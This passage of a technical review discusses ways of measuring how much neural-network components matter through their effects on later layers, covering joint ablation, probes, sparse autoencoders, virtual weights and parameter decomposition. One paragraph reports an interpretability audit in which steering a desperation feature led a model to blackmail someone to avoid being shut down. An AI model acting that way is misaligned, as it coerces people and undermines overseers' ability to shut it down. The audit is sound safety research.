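The next-layer form measures small steps. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, remove whole layers and measure how this changes what a later layer writes. If h is the residual stream and layer i adds gᵢ(h) to it, the effect of layer i on a later layer j is

δᵢⱼ(h) = gⱼ( h + gᵢ(h) ) − gⱼ(h)

This is the change in the output of the reader, layer j, when layer i is zero-ablated. If the change is zero, layer j writes the same output whether or not layer i is ablated.

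With three or more layers, Kim and Lim isolate the part that needs all of them. Let F^S(h) be the residual stream after only the layers in S have acted, in their normal order. For a set T of layers,

U_T(h) = sum over subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · F^S(h)

For three layers, this takes the result of all three, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds back the results of the single layers, and subtracts the untouched input. For two layers, it equals δᵢⱼ. All the terms reduce to outputs of the last layer in T under different inputs, so Kim and Lim divide by what that layer actually writes when all the others are present:

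joint score of T = ‖U_T(h)‖ / ‖what the last layer in T writes‖

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Because the parts of the last layer's output can point in opposite directions, the score can exceed 1 and is not a share of that output.

The same formula works for single components. Taking a and b as the earlier members and p as the last, the joint part at x = 1 is

p(1, 1) − p(1, 0) − p(0, 1) + p(0, 0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

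and the score is 1. It identifies a and b as interacting without a known starting point, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* requires. If p were ReLU(a + b − 1), which needs both inputs, the joint part would be +1 and the score would again be 1. The sign separates backups from components that need each other, but the score discards it.

Kim and Lim applied the measure to groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. They compared each model's earliest available checkpoint with its final version. The average score rose from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80 for pairs, and from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40 for groups of six. Training therefore makes what a layer writes depend more on combinations of earlier layers.

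To test whether the joint part affects the model's predictions, the researchers subtracted it from the residual stream just after the last layer in the group. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but the gap varied widely. With groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, against 2-fold for the random vector. With groups of four in Amber-7B, it rose 1.1-fold, against 1.04-fold for the random vector.

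A random vector is a weak control because, as Shafran and Geva found, a language model's output is sensitive to only a small share of the directions in its residual stream, and a random vector mostly misses them. Many vectors that the model itself produces might have a larger effect. The test shows that the joint part affects later computation, but not that it matters more than other parts of the same layer's output.

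The joint score also leaves out what each layer contributes separately. In Pythia-1B, the pair of adjacent layers with the lowest joint score was near the start of the network. Removing it raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the pair with the highest score raised it to only 90.6. Kim and Lim also note that a layer with weak interactions may still have a large contribution of its own. Another limit is that scoring a group of k layers takes 2ᵏ runs.

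### Rescaling a reader

Reader-based scores can change even when the network's function stays the same. Multiplying q's input weight by a positive number k and its output weight by 1/k leaves y unchanged for every input, since ReLU(kc)/k = ReLU(c). But a unit step in c now moves q by k units, so c's next-layer score becomes k² + 1. With k = 10, it is 101 instead of 2. Doing the same to s with k = 2 would raise e's score from 1 to 4, above c's original score.

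Trained networks allow many such changes. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attention head in which only the product of two matrices affects the output. Altering both matrices does not change the network's behaviour as long as their product stays the same. The researchers argue that a description of a network should not depend on such choices.

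One solution is to measure what a reader sends on instead of its activation. For q, this is the activation times its output weight, which is kc · (1/k) = c for any k. Component c then scores 2 again. Such rescaling of neurons inside a layer doesn't affect Kim and Lim's measure, because it uses what the whole layer adds to the residual stream.

Dividing each reader's change by its usual size also removes the dependence on k. At x = 1, setting c to 0 removes all of q's activation, whether that activation is 1 or 10. But this relative measure gives a reader that barely affects the output the same weight as one that affects it strongly. If another neuron copied c and the output multiplied it by 0.001, that neuron would count as much as q.

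Neither solution deals with duplicated readers. Replacing q with two copies, each with half the output weight, leaves the function unchanged, but the score based on activations rises from 2 to 3 and the score based on what the readers send on falls from 2 to 1.5. The rescaling step in the Local Interaction Basis avoids this because neurons that always take the same value form a single direction. It would also combine q and r, which always have the same value.

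### Which readers count

The score of c is 2 if the readers are q and r, 1 if the only reader is q, and 0 if the readers are p and s. It is also 0 if the only reader is y, and this choice of reader makes the output effect a special case of the definition. A critic of reader-based measures could object that a researcher can get almost any ranking by choosing the readers.

Summing a component's effects on all later components favours early layers, because they have more components after them. Scoring components by their direct contributions to the logits has the opposite bias, towards late layers. Averaging the effects instead of summing them corrects for the number of later components, but gives a low score to a component that strongly affects only one specialised later component.

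Importance scores also depend on the size of the units being scored. Oskin scored contributions to the output first by attention channel and then by attention head, with 64 channels in each head. Scoring by head reduced the number of components behind a prediction by more than half and raised attention's apparent share by two thirds. Summing over readers has the same problem, because one head can count as one reader or as 64.

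Which readers to measure depends on the question. An auditor concerned with a single decision should choose the output, and one concerned with later retraining should choose q and r. In either case, the researcher should name the readers before measuring and report each effect separately, because a total of 2 for c could mean that one reader changed a lot or that two changed a little.

Separate scores for each later component also preserve information that a total would lose. In Mohapatra and Bassett's test of Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the task more than doubled an early head's influence on one later head and moved its influence on another from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

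### Readers that do not exist

Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Because the probe is not part of the network, its success shows only that the property can be predicted from the activations. The network's later components may not use that information.

Component d illustrates the difference. It is an exact copy of x, so a probe or a new ReLU neuron inside the network could recover x from it perfectly. But no existing component takes d as input, so none can recover anything from it. Extractability by a probe is the weaker notion, because a probe with the same weights as an existing component can recover whatever that component can, but the reverse does not follow.

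Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, narrow this gap by giving the probe the same form as a component of the network. They measure how much information such a probe could extract about a property A from the activations h:

I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h)

Here V is the set of functions that the component could compute for some choice of weights, and H_V(A | h) is the lowest average of −log f(A | h) that any function f in V achieves. The first term is the same quantity computed without access to h. If V includes every function, the result is the ordinary mutual information between h and A.

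Unrestricted probes are of little use for measuring what later components can observe. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a language model's activations contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so a sufficiently powerful probe could extract that information from either one.

They built a probe in the form of an attention head and trained it to recover syntax trees, which record which word depends on which. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, all language models. It could not extract this much from an untrained model, so training had made the information easier for an attention head to extract.

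Pimentel and colleagues then used the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute, without training anything. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree. BERT might still use syntax, since several heads could each use part of the information. But the trained probe showed only what a head with suitable weights could do.

Information that only a probe extracts can still matter if the network may change. Fine-tuning could make a later component read d, and a probe would show in advance what information that component could get from it. For the current network, however, a probe can be misleading about a component's importance even when the component shifts the probe's output. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), three components shifted a readout of a concept by amounts within 12 per cent of one another, but their effects on the model's behaviour differed by a factor of 7.4.

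### Whether the readers must matter too

A component might strongly affect a reader that affects nothing else. Suppose d fed a neuron t that no later component read. Setting d to 0 would change t, so d would get a positive score even though removing both would not change the network's output. We could count only readers that matter, but if a reader matters only through its own readers, we would have to check those too, and so on until the output. The reader-based measure then seems to be only an indirect way to measure the effect on the output.

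This can happen with the Local Interaction Basis, because each layer's scores depend on the features kept in the next layer, and these depend on the layer after that. Suppose the five components varied independently. Because q and r are always equal, the method keeps their sum as a direction and drops their difference. Raising q and r together has no effect on y, so the method then drops the sum as well. No remaining feature responds to c, so c scores 0 instead of 2.

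Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a version that measures sensitivity at the final layer directly. In one of the modular addition models, it needed 131 connections across attention and 82 across the MLP to preserve accuracy, while the layer-by-layer version needed 133 and 82. They preferred the layer-by-layer version because it took less computation. Since both versions depend on the final layer, their similar results do not show how a measure that stops at the next layer would perform.

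A researcher can stop the regress after one step by testing each reader separately. Setting q to 0 lowers y from 2 to 1, and setting r to 0 raises it to 3, so both readers matter. Component c therefore keeps its score of 2, while d's effect on t adds nothing to its score. Because this rule relies on single ablation, it has the same problem of missing readers that have backups. At x = 1, a component that fed only a would score 0, because removing a alone doesn't change the output.

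Alternatively, the researcher can choose readers for a reason unrelated to their effect on the output, for example because an engineer plans to edit them or because their function is already known. The measure then shows what those readers can observe, but a separate experiment is needed to find out whether the network uses it.

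## Whether a change that later components observe is also used

Setting c to 0 in the five-component network changes q and r but leaves the output at 2. Researchers saw something similar on a larger scale in GPT-2 small when they replaced a whole layer's activations with a simplified version.

### The same output by a different route

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope they are the units the original network computes with.

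An SAE usually learns to reproduce the activations as closely as possible. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that this favours features that account for a lot of the activations, whether or not the network uses them. They compared three ways of training an SAE. Let a be the layer's activations, â the SAE's version of them, and S a penalty on the activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. The losses are

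local loss = ‖â − a‖² + S

output loss = K + S

combined loss = K + S + β · sum over later layers k of ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

K is the KL divergence between the network's outputs with â and with a, and âₖ and aₖ are the activations of a later layer k in the same two runs. The constant β weights the last term. Training updates only the SAE, not the original network.

Suppose an SAE for the first layer of the five-component network reconstructs c as 5 instead of 1. This error adds 16 to the local loss but nothing to the output loss, because q and r both rise to 5 and cancel. It adds 32β to the combined loss, 16β each from q and r. If the SAE gets d wrong instead, only the local loss rises.

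The main experiment used the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with a dictionary of 46,080 features. Braun and colleagues picked one SAE of each type so that each raised the model's prediction loss by a similar amount when inserted. The loss without an SAE was 3.139.

| Training loss | Features active per token | Features active on any text | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
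| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Combined | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For about the same damage, local training needed 2.5 times as many active features as output training. Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training text noticeably helped the local SAE. Braun and colleagues conclude that it must be learning features that are not the most important for the model's performance. The comparison favours the other two methods, since they train on a quantity closely related to the one in the last column. Braun and colleagues reply that a good description of a network should explain its performance.

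The SAE trained only on the output had a much larger error at every later layer, although its final predictions were about as good as the local SAE's. With the combined loss, the errors in later layers were almost the same as with local training. Braun and colleagues infer that the output-trained SAE sends activations along a different path through the network, possibly by exploiting a transformation that the original network uses for something else or not at all.

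Some of this difference is only in scale. Away from the first token, the output-trained SAE shrank the layer 6 activations to 31 per cent of their usual length on average, compared with 56 per cent for the combined SAE and 92 per cent for the local one. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each component reads it, so the shrinkage may have little effect on later components. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the fit improved greatly, but the three types of SAE still differed in much the same way.

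The comparison also measures what later components receive rather than what they compute, so part of the error at layer 10 may be error carried forward from layer 6.

Repeating the training gives better evidence of different routes. Two SAEs trained on the output from different random starting points learned quite different features, while the local and combined methods each found similar features both times. Many internal descriptions can therefore produce nearly the same output, and a score based on the output alone cannot distinguish them. Including the later layers in the score narrows the choice. But a description that matches those layers more closely is not necessarily better, because the network may not use everything they contain.

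Layer 10 contains an example of activity that the network barely uses. The activations there vary most along a direction that separates the first token of a text from the rest. After the first token, the local SAE accurately reproduced the values along this direction, while the combined SAE's values had a correlation of only 0.262 with the originals. Replacing the value along this direction with one from another text changed the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.01, the smallest effect among the 30 directions with the most variation. In a map of both dictionaries, one region of features pointing away from this direction contained 593 features from the local SAE and 2 from the combined SAE.

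It is less clear whether later components respond to the direction. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues set β to a fiftieth of its value at layer 6, so training only weakly penalized the combined SAE for losing anything that affected only the later activations.

### Using a feature's readers to predict its effect

If researchers know which later features a feature affects, they may be able to predict whether it affects the output. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates this with two features, A and B. Both respond to the word "green" and directly promote tokens related to green. When a prompt asks for the colour of grass, both become active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Suppressing B changes the model's answer to "Red", but suppressing A doesn't change the answer.

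Feature A feeds later features that deal with hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. Feature B feeds later features that name colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that A should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When asked for the hex value of green, the model answered 00FF00, and suppressing A changed the answer to 0000FF, the code for blue.

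To find a feature's readers, the researchers start from the virtual weights between features. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one feature on another through the residual stream, and it is the same for every input. They then weight it by statistics on how much the two features are active together. The resulting score, called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), is zero for two features that are never active on the same text, even if the virtual weight between them is large.

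They tested these rankings on ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and suppressing the others did not. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The researchers varied the order of the candidates and scored each ranking as

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

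Zero is a perfect score, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, but the task remained difficult. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The note gives no error bars, and repeated rankings of the same ten groups are not independent tests. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

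The ranking model received descriptions of the downstream features and could reason about their meaning. The test therefore supports looking at which downstream features a component affects, but it doesn't test whether a component that changes those features more also changes the output more.

Anthropic also used the method in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditors had several features related to desperation and a test scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature led the model to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. This is a single case, and the descriptions of the connections are the researchers' interpretation.

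### Why a large connection is weak evidence of use

The weighting by joint activity matters because a large virtual weight may do nothing useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. All of these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set each one independently, and some are by-products of others. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

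They give each virtual weight w two scores:

effectiveness of w = ½ · average over x of the variance, under the output distribution p, of the logit changes due to w

helpfulness of w = average over x of ( loss without w − loss with w )

Effectiveness is the quadratic approximation to KL divergence described earlier. Helpfulness also shows whether a weight improves the predictions.

For a weight that leads directly to the logit of a token j, effectiveness reduces to

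½ · w² · average over x of s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ the probability of the token. For example, with s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, more than a hundred times as much.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model correctly completes with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight raises the logit of "utions" every time "IN" appears, but other paths lower it again. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect makes the predictions worse. When the weights from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "E" comes second, behind "T", which is more likely than "E" to follow "IN".

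The size of these weights is a poor guide to their effect. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the highest.

Connections can also cancel before they reach the output. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, with a slope of −0.993 when one is plotted against the other. The direct weights alone therefore overstate how much the feature depends on where a token is. The cancellation resembles that in component c, except that the two paths meet at an internal feature instead of at the output. The more important connections are negative ones that stop the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space.

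To test the scores on the whole model, Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. The loss was 3.38 at the start. Removing 70 per cent of the weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size did far more damage. Size can still identify helpful weights, though, as it did for a feature for Chinese text, whose largest weights led to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

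A connection can be used and still be harmful. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range. All the sampled weights at the top were helpful, and within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight had an effectiveness score at least ten times as high as that of any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues treat TWERA as a proxy for effectiveness, assuming that large effects inside a model reach its output. In their model, a closely related score based on joint activity gave results similar to effectiveness. However, that model has only one layer, so few later components could absorb a change. In a deeper model, self-repair can offset much of an intervention's effect before it reaches the output, so the proxy may be less accurate. The assumption matters most in large models, but it is hard to check there because effectiveness and helpfulness are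 difficult to compute for all the connections.

### Similar shifts in a readout, different effects on the answer

Even when a change is relevant to the task, its size inside the network can be a poor guide to its effect on the answer. One example is the three components in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that moved a concept readout by similar amounts. The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer language model. Each prompt contained a table that matched four languages with letters, such as Japanese with K, followed by a passage in one of those languages. The model had to give the letter for the passage's language without being told which language it was.

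The experimenter then patched in activations from a prompt whose passage was in a different language. If the patch carried the new language and the model used it, the model should choose the letter for that language in the original table. The other prompt has its own table, so copying its answer would not normally produce this letter.

All three patches were at layer 39. One replaced the whole residual stream, one the attention output, and one the output of a single attention head. The experimenter measured their internal effect with a lens, a fixed linear map from the residual stream to a score for each token, by ranking the new language's name among all tokens on a logarithmic scale.

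All three patches moved the name up by 1.63 to 1.83 powers of ten. But patching the residual stream raised the new letter's lead over the other wrong letters by 2.56, while the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. The model switched to the new letter in 29 of 80 prompt pairs with the residual stream patch, 1 with the attention patch and none with the single-head patch.

The readout shifts look especially close because the scale is logarithmic. They correspond to rank improvements of about 43 and 68 times, a ratio of 1.6, which is still much smaller than the 7.4-fold difference in the effect on the answer. Within each type of patch, the readout shift also predicted the effect on individual prompts only weakly, with correlations of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08.

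The model does use some of what the lens detects. Removing the new language's lens direction from the patched residual stream reduced how often the model chose the predicted letter by 11 to 19 percentage points. Removing a random direction, scaled to take away the same amount of activation, changed the rate by about one point at most. At least half of the patch's effect remained without the language direction, and the study does not identify the source of this remaining effect. A patch to the whole stream replaces everything the earlier layers have written at those positions, which may include other information that the answer depends on. The attention patch leaves most of what those layers wrote in place.

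The lens, like a probe, is not a component of the model. These results are therefore evidence against measuring importance by the size of a readout shift, but they don't show whether changes in the model's own later components would predict the answer better. The behavioural comparison also comes from one model and one kind of task.

### How much a layer writes

A simpler internal measure is how much a layer changes the residual stream. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, compared this with the accuracy that a model loses when the layer is missing. They studied two small hybrid models, which combine attention with mechanisms that process long texts at lower cost. For each layer they computed

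norm change = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖

where h_before and h_after are the residual stream on either side of the layer. Skipping a layer sets h_after equal to h_before, so on the same input this is also the relative size of the change that reaches the next layer.

Across the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, norm change correlated with the average loss of accuracy on two sets of exam questions (r = 0.547). In Falcon-H1-0.5B, the correlation was 0.265. Norm change thus accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss between layers in the first model and 7 per cent in the second.

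Both figures need some caution. The first layer of the Qwen model has a norm change of 1.98, while the two types of layer average 0.50 and 0.59 when it is excluded. It is also one of the two layers whose removal does the most damage. One such point can strongly affect a correlation across 24 layers, and Borobia and colleagues do not report the correlation without this layer.

In the Falcon model, each block runs attention and a second mechanism in parallel. The experimenters removed one mechanism at a time but measured the norm change of the whole block. Both mechanisms in a block therefore have the same norm change, even if removing them has different effects. This may have weakened the correlation.

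As another internal measure, Borobia and colleagues converted hidden states directly into token probabilities and computed the KL divergence between the normal and ablated runs. This divergence had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy (−0.070 in the Qwen model and −0.005 in the Falcon model). One late component of the Falcon model had a KL divergence of 32.0, which stood out from the other values they describe. But removing that type of component from the whole last third of the model reduced accuracy on MMLU, one of the two question sets, only from 56.8 to 53.8 per cent.

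Some of this may be because the inputs differ. The internal measures come from 512 tokens of Wikipedia text and the accuracy scores from exam questions, so a component that affects how the model predicts ordinary text could score highly without helping to answer the questions. Comparing internal and output effects on the same inputs would remove this problem.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes some layers much more than others, which raises the related question of whether the layers that change most also matter most for the new task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, with two datasets for each task.

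To measure change, they computed the KL divergence between each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, then averaged it over the heads in each layer. To measure importance, they applied attribution patching to the connections between components in the fine-tuned model, kept the 400 highest-scoring connections, and summed their scores by layer.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than the attention changes were. Li and colleagues measured this with an entropy score that is 1 when a quantity is spread evenly over all layers and 0 when it is all in one layer. The importance scores had entropies of 0.40 to 0.74, consistently lower than those of the attention changes. In a separate comparison of the layers' representations, the largest changes were in about the last tenth of each network.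 Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak but report no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge.

Real patching of the top 400 connections reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and task, while patching 400 random connections reduced it by 44 to 67 per cent. The selected connections therefore matter more than average, but many of the others matter too. This comparison does not test whether the scores rank individual layers correctly.

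The mismatch between change and importance may not count against downstream measures. Change is measured by comparing the network before and after fine-tuning, whereas a downstream effect comes from intervening in a single network. An important layer may hardly change because it already does what the new task requires. The measure of change also covers only attention, while the importance scores cover both attention and the MLP, so a layer could be important because of its MLP even if its attention stays the same.

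Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task usually reduced performance on a different kind of task, and that the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their top-ranked connections. When the researchers froze the shared components and fine-tuned only the rest of the model, performance on the other task partly recovered.

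## Importance of a piece of the weights as how far it can be ablated

The measures so far score components that a researcher has already picked out, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned direction. A weight matrix does not come already divided into parts, and it can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in infinitely many ways.

The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes on two numbers unchanged, can be split in more than one way. One split has a piece for each number. Another has one piece that passes on the average of the two numbers and one that passes on each number's difference from that average. On the input (1, 0), the first split needs only one piece, while the second needs both. On (1, 1), the first split needs both pieces, while the second needs only the piece for the average. Which pieces matter depends on the split, and which split needs fewer pieces depends on the inputs,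 so researchers have to find the pieces and their importance together.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* sets three conditions for a good split of a network's weights into pieces. The pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each piece should span few layers and few directions. In the paper's example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Changing those weights changes the output on text that draws on this fact, while setting them to zero should have no effect on other text.

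### Reading and writing vectors

The simplest possible piece is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix made from a reading vector V and a writing vector U. If the layer receives the activations h, the subcomponent computes the single number V · h and writes that multiple of U. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* expresses each weight matrix W as a sum of C subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

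C can be larger than the number of rows or columns, because networks can store more separate computations in a matrix than it has dimensions.

A subcomponent can be idle on an input because the activations h have no component along its read direction V, or because what it writes has no effect on later components. For example, if V = (1, −1) and the write direction U is (2, 1), the activations (3, 1) give V · h = 2, so the subcomponent writes 2U = (4, 2). The activations (3, 3) give V · h = 0, so it writes nothing.

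*Interpretability in Parameter Space* relates these two cases to the forward and backward passes of training. Reading vectors should align with activations that occur on the forward pass, and writing vectors with gradients passed back from the output. A direction with no activations or no effect on the output would then not belong to any piece.

### What was wrong with gradient attributions

The method in that paper, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses pieces as large as the whole network. On each input, it estimates the importance of a piece P from the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights θ:

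attribution of P on x = √( average over outputs o of ( ∂f_o(x)/∂θ · P )² )

APD then runs the network with only the k pieces that have the highest attributions, and trains those pieces to reproduce the original output.

This is gradient times change, applied to weights, so it has the same problem with saturation. Suppose each of the five first-layer weights in the five-component network is a piece. At x = 1, the attributions are 1 for e's weight and 0 for the other four, because p is at its cap and the two effects of c cancel. With k = 1, only e stays on and the output is 1 instead of 2. With k = 2, APD has to choose one more piece from the four tied at zero, although only adding a or b would restore the output.

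Such errors do more damage here than in a ranking of fixed components. If the attributions switch on the wrong pieces, training changes those pieces to perform computations that belong to others. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that systematic errors of this kind bias the decomposition itself.

APD also needs the researcher to choose k in advance, usually without knowing how many pieces the network uses on an input, and its results are very sensitive to this choice. It also uses a lot of memory, since every piece takes up as much space as the original network.

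### Importance as ablatability

The successor method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), defines importance by ablation instead of attribution. A subcomponent is unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance value g between 0 and 1, which varies with the input. An ablation multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

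m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r anywhere in [0, 1]

Every subcomponent has its own r. The values of g are valid for an input x if

f(x | masked weights) ≈ f(x | original weights) for every choice of the r's

If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be fully present, partly ablated or absent. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent can't be ablated at all. If g is 0.95, the subcomponent can be reduced by up to 5 per cent.

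A set of pieces can give the right output when all the unimportant ones are switched off, yet reveal nothing about how the original network works. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives an example built from many unrelated networks, each an expert in one of the original network's tasks. Each expert is given an equal share of the difference between the original weights and the sum of the experts' weights, so that the resulting pieces add up to the original network. The right expert alone still performs each task. Partial ablations and other combinations would expose the problem, because the unrelated pieces produce the right output only in certain combinations.

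This definition also differs from ablating one subcomponent at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes that self-repair may preserve an output when one important subcomponent is missing, so a subcomponent can be important even if the output does not depend on it in Lewis's sense. Ablating subcomponents in combination can detect such cases because it also removes the ones that compensate for the missing subcomponent.

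### How SPD learns the pieces and their importance

Setting every g to 1 always satisfies the definition, since nothing is ever ablated. SPD therefore needs a reason to lower the values as well as a reason to keep the output unchanged. Its training combines three kinds of loss:

faithfulness loss = (1/N) · sum over all weights of ( W − sum over c of U_c V_cᵀ )²

reconstruction loss = average over sampled masks of D( f(x | masked weights), f(x | original weights) )

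minimality loss = sum over all subcomponents of g^p

N is the number of weights in the network, D is a measure of difference such as KL divergence or squared error, and p is a positive exponent that the researcher chooses. The total is a weighted sum.

Testing every possible mask is impossible, so SPD draws each r at random. One draw per training step was enough in the experiments. Masking all layers at once makes the reconstruction loss noisy, so a second version masks one layer at a time. Both versions compare the final outputs.

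Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. This predictor takes only the number V · h as input and returns a value clipped to between 0 and 1. It can easily learn that a subcomponent is unimportant when V · h is zero. It is harder for it to predict when the subcomponent's output will have no effect on later layers, because this may depend on other activations that the predictor does not receive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges this problem and suggests giving predictors access to more of the network.

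SPD's minimality loss penalises g, whereas APD penalises the size of the weights, which makes its pieces too small. If a subcomponent's g wrongly falls to zero, training can still correct it in SPD, because random masks partly switch the subcomponent on.

### The weights of the five-component network

Treat the five weights from x to a, b, c, d and e as subcomponents. All of them equal 1, so at x = 1 each component's activation equals its mask, and the output is

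y = min(m_a + m_b, 1) + m_c − m_c + m_e

To keep y at 2, m_e must always be 1, so e gets g = 1. The masks of c and d make no difference, so both get g = 0. The masks of a and b must add up to at least 1. Each mask can go as low as its g, so g_a + g_b ≥ 1.

Many pairs of values satisfy this condition, and the minimality exponent decides between them.

| Exponent p | Penalty for g = 1 and 0 | Penalty for g = 0.5 and 0.5 | Preferred solution |
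|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | one gets 1, the other 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | any split that adds up to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | both get 0.5 |

With an exponent below 1, one of the two backups gets full importance and the other looks as irrelevant as d, while with an exponent above 1, each gets 0.5. This value means that both weights can be halved at the same time, not that either one contributes half of the output. At x = 0.25, where p is below its cap, both get 1 for any exponent.

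*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used exponents of 1 and 2 in its experiments. The paper explains that an exponent above 1 does not reward splitting a needed subcomponent into smaller ones. If both halves are still necessary, each gets a value of 1 and the penalty doubles. Components a and b differ from such halves because either can replace the other.

These values are based on the assumption that no mask damages the output, but training only makes damage rare. If a and b both had g = 0.4, about 6 per cent of random draws would give masks that add up to less than 1, though never to less than 0.8. This would barely raise the average reconstruction loss, but a search for the most harmful masks would find it.

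SPD would probably not split the first layer into five weights. Since x is the only input, one subcomponent that writes to all five components gives the same matrix, with a minimality loss of 1. Separate weights would give a loss of 2 with an exponent of 1, and 1.5 with an exponent of 2.

The choice of pieces matters more in the next layer, where c feeds both q and r. If the two weights that read c are separate subcomponents, each gets g = 1, because masking one without the other changes y to 1 or 3. If a single subcomponent reads c and writes equally to q and r, any mask changes q and r by the same amount. These changes cancel in y, so the subcomponent gets g = 0. The minimality loss favours the single subcomponent, which pushes SPD towards combining two cancelling paths into one piece and scoring it as unimportant.

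### Comparing hidden activations as well

SPD measures the effect of ablation only at the output, so it counts component c as unimportant. A reconstruction loss that also compared activations inside the network would give a different result. The table shows the lowest valid values at x = 1 for three versions.

| Weight | Output only | Output and p, q, r, s | Output and what the next layer's weights pick up |
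|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | add up to at least 1 | add up to at least 1 | 1 each |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In some experiments, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* trains APD's selected pieces to reproduce some hidden activations as well as the output, since they might otherwise reach the same output by a different computation. This also helps train deeper models, because the pieces can match the original model layer by layer.

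However, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues against matching hidden activations everywhere. Theories of how networks pack many computations into few neurons predict that unused pieces add small amounts of noise, which the nonlinearities filter out. A loss that compares values before the ReLU would count this noise as important. The last column of the table has the same problem with a and b, since it requires both to stay fully on even though p's cap makes one of them unnecessary. The paper leaves the right balance as an open problem.

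SPD no longer compares hidden activations. Its layer-by-layer version masks one layer at a time but still measures the damage at the output, so it does not solve the problem with c.

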